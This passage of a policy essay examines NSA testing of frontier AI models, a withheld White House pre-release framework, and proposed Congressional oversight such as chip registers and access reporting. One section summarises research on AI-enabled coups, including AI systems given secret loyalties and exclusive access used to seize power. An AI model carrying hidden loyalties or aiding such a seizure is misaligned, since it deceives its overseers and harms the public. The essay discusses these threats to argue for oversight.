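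The NSA is also interested in using the abilities it tests for. DiMolfetta, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but didn't name the models or say that the NSA had rejected any. The claim is plausible, because the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But it relies on one journalist's unnamed sources, and the NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI. If the report is accurate, the government has created much of the compulsory approval process for new models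 that the June order ruled out.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a campaign group, had sued to obtain the text, the names of the companies taking part and the framework's legal basis.

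The government refused to release anything, despite having reached an agreement with the group in September (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). But it had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

| Withheld records | Date | Pages |
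|---|---|---|
| The framework | 31 July | 7 |
| Draft of an executive order, cited for the legal authority | 24 May | 7 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" for early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 |

The dates show that the government was already clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. It drew their names from the companies' confidential customer lists. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access, "with no oversight from Congress". The list is good evidence for the claim about customers, but it doesn't show that the framework lets officials block a release.

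Many members of Congress seem to know little more than the public. In September the Senate's Democratic leader asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing models (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026)). In October two Democratic senators asked whether the industry had influenced the White House's still-secret AI framework (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). That month the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on military uses of AI, including contracts with suppliers (Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). As the minority party, Democrats could not issue subpoenas on their own. The intelligence committees may have learned more in secret.

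On 4 October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI policy, which would consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, co-leads the group. Clayton oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice. The arrangement gives the NSA's supervisor a large part in deciding how much power the agency should have over AI companies.

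### The limit on Americans' data

The most specific known restriction on the NSA's use of a frontier model is in its classified contract with Anthropic. In May, when the contract was almost complete, officials told the New York Times that it would bar the agency from using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies, according to the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies accepted the limit because the law already restricts how they can gather information on Americans.

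Outsiders can't check how well the limit works. The contract is secret, and its final wording may differ from what the officials described. The NSA also collects messages that Americans exchange with foreigners, so much of the limit's effect depends on whether the contract counts those as Americans' data. Anthropic might not be able to see how analysts use its model on a classified network.

A company that discovered a breach would risk losing government business if it complained. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring. The Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply chain threat for insisting on restrictions.

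### Does only the NSA have the skill?

The agency's two roles conflict. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the NSA can help fix it or keep it secret and use it for spying. The agency reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years before somebody leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to disrupt hospitals and companies around the world.

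NSA directors have long had to manage this conflict. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before becoming director, General Joshua Rudd promised to balance four roles, including leading the NSA, commanding the military's cyber forces and protecting the government's most sensitive networks. A group that reviewed surveillance for President Barack Obama in 2013 recommended moving the NSA's defensive work into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016.

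Supporters can answer that no other agency could do this work. Even Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

VandeHei's claim that only the NSA has the skill and staff to attack top models is too strong when applied to ordinary testing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to its parent, NIST. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with those companies provide for testing in classified environments. The claim is more convincing for codebreaking, where the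 NSA has experts and secrets that no civilian body could match.

This is a good reason for the NSA to test models but a poor one for it to control the results, especially if it can benefit from keeping them secret. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

### Could exclusive access let a few people seize power?

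*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), argues that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country, even an established democracy. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. In August 1991, the coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of such helpers, whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer of them.

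Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They might then stage a coup, build their own military force or gradually dismantle democratic checks.

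The danger from exclusive access is the most relevant to a secret lead. Bush gave way over Stellar Wind partly because he could not easily lose all the senior officials who were threatening to resign, which shows why it matters how many people a secret programme needs. An AI system that analysed intercepts or drafted legal opinions in their place would not put that pressure on a president unless its developers had trained it to refuse such work.

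A government could get exclusive access to a model without a technical lead, by stopping a company from releasing it and letting the NSA go on using it. This would be possible even if, as a sceptic could argue, nobody in 2026 had a large enough lead, since several companies were close together and China was not far behind. Nothing on the public record shows that a government has done this, but VandeHei's report of rejected models makes it a fair question for Congress to ask.

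Another difficulty for the argument is that a language model can't guard a parliament or arrest an opponent, and armies in 2026 still needed huge numbers of people. Davidson and colleagues mainly have later systems in mind, including military robots. Their gradual route would need less force, though, because a government that already controls the police could use AI to watch its opponents.

Coups are also very rare in rich democracies, probably in part because plotters need many people to help them. Their rarity is reassuring only if the reasons for it continue to hold.

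Sharing the most capable models widely would prevent exclusive access but could also help criminals and hostile states. Davidson and colleagues therefore favour sharing access among several institutions that can check one another. They also suggest training models to refuse to help with a coup and testing them for hidden loyalties. Their argument depends on abilities that AI may not acquire for years, if ever. But most of the oversight they recommend would be useful anyway, because it would help to catch ordinary abuses.

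### Registers, auditors and thresholds

Congress could require each intelligence agency to keep a classified register of its AI chips. The register would cover rented chips as well as owned ones, and list where they are and what models they run. An auditor could compare it with invoices and electricity bills. If the NSA declared 5,000 chips like those in Colossus at one site, for example, they should use about:

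5,000 × 1.5 kW = 7,500 kW, or 7.5 megawatts

A much higher bill would need an explanation, though the reason might be disks and codebreaking machines. The register would be valuable to foreign spies, so very few people could have copies.

Compute thresholds are another option. An order Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and organisations to report clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models, but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

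The old American threshold for computing clusters was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in one data centre. The estimates of the NSA's chips ranged from 10,000 to 135,000 H100 equivalents, so the agency might never have crossed it. A threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, would be more useful.

Training thresholds would miss most of what an agency is likely to do:

| Activity | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
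|---|---|---|
| Training a model the size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Training an Arabic model like Unit 8200's (illustrative size) | 8 × 10²² | No, about 1,250 times too small |
| Further training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 on secret text | 2.4 × 10²² | No, about 4,000 times too small |
| Using a company's unreleased model | None | No |

A reporting rule for agencies should therefore also cover access. It could require an agency to tell both intelligence committees whenever it used a model the public couldn't get, or a version without the usual safeguards. The agency would report when it got access, for what purpose, and why others did not have access. This would take little work and cover the kind of lead best supported by evidence.

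Members of Congress would also need experts to help them understand these reports. Since 2015 the surveillance court has had a panel of outsiders with security clearances who can argue against the government or explain technology. Congress could create a similar group for AI, with the right to run its own tests on the agencies' models. The group should report to the committees, because if it worked for the executive branch, an agency could ignore it and a president could dismiss its experts. The executive branch also grants security clearances, so the law would have to stop it from revoking an expert's clearance as punishment.

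The government already has a partial precedent for not leaving the final decision to the NSA alone. When an agency finds an unknown software flaw, officials from several departments decide together whether to disclose it or keep it for spying. The NSA provides the secretariat, which gives it a lot of influence, but other departments can argue for disclosure. A similar group could decide when to share a model's test results or delay its release, and could give the intelligence committees a record of every case.

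None of these measures would work against a president who was willing to break the law and had enough loyal officials to help. Auditors can't inspect a building they don't know about, and the members of Congress who received the reports might belong to the president's party and prefer not to ask questions. The measures would still force officials who wanted to hide a programme to lie to Congress in writing, and some of the people involved would probably refuse.
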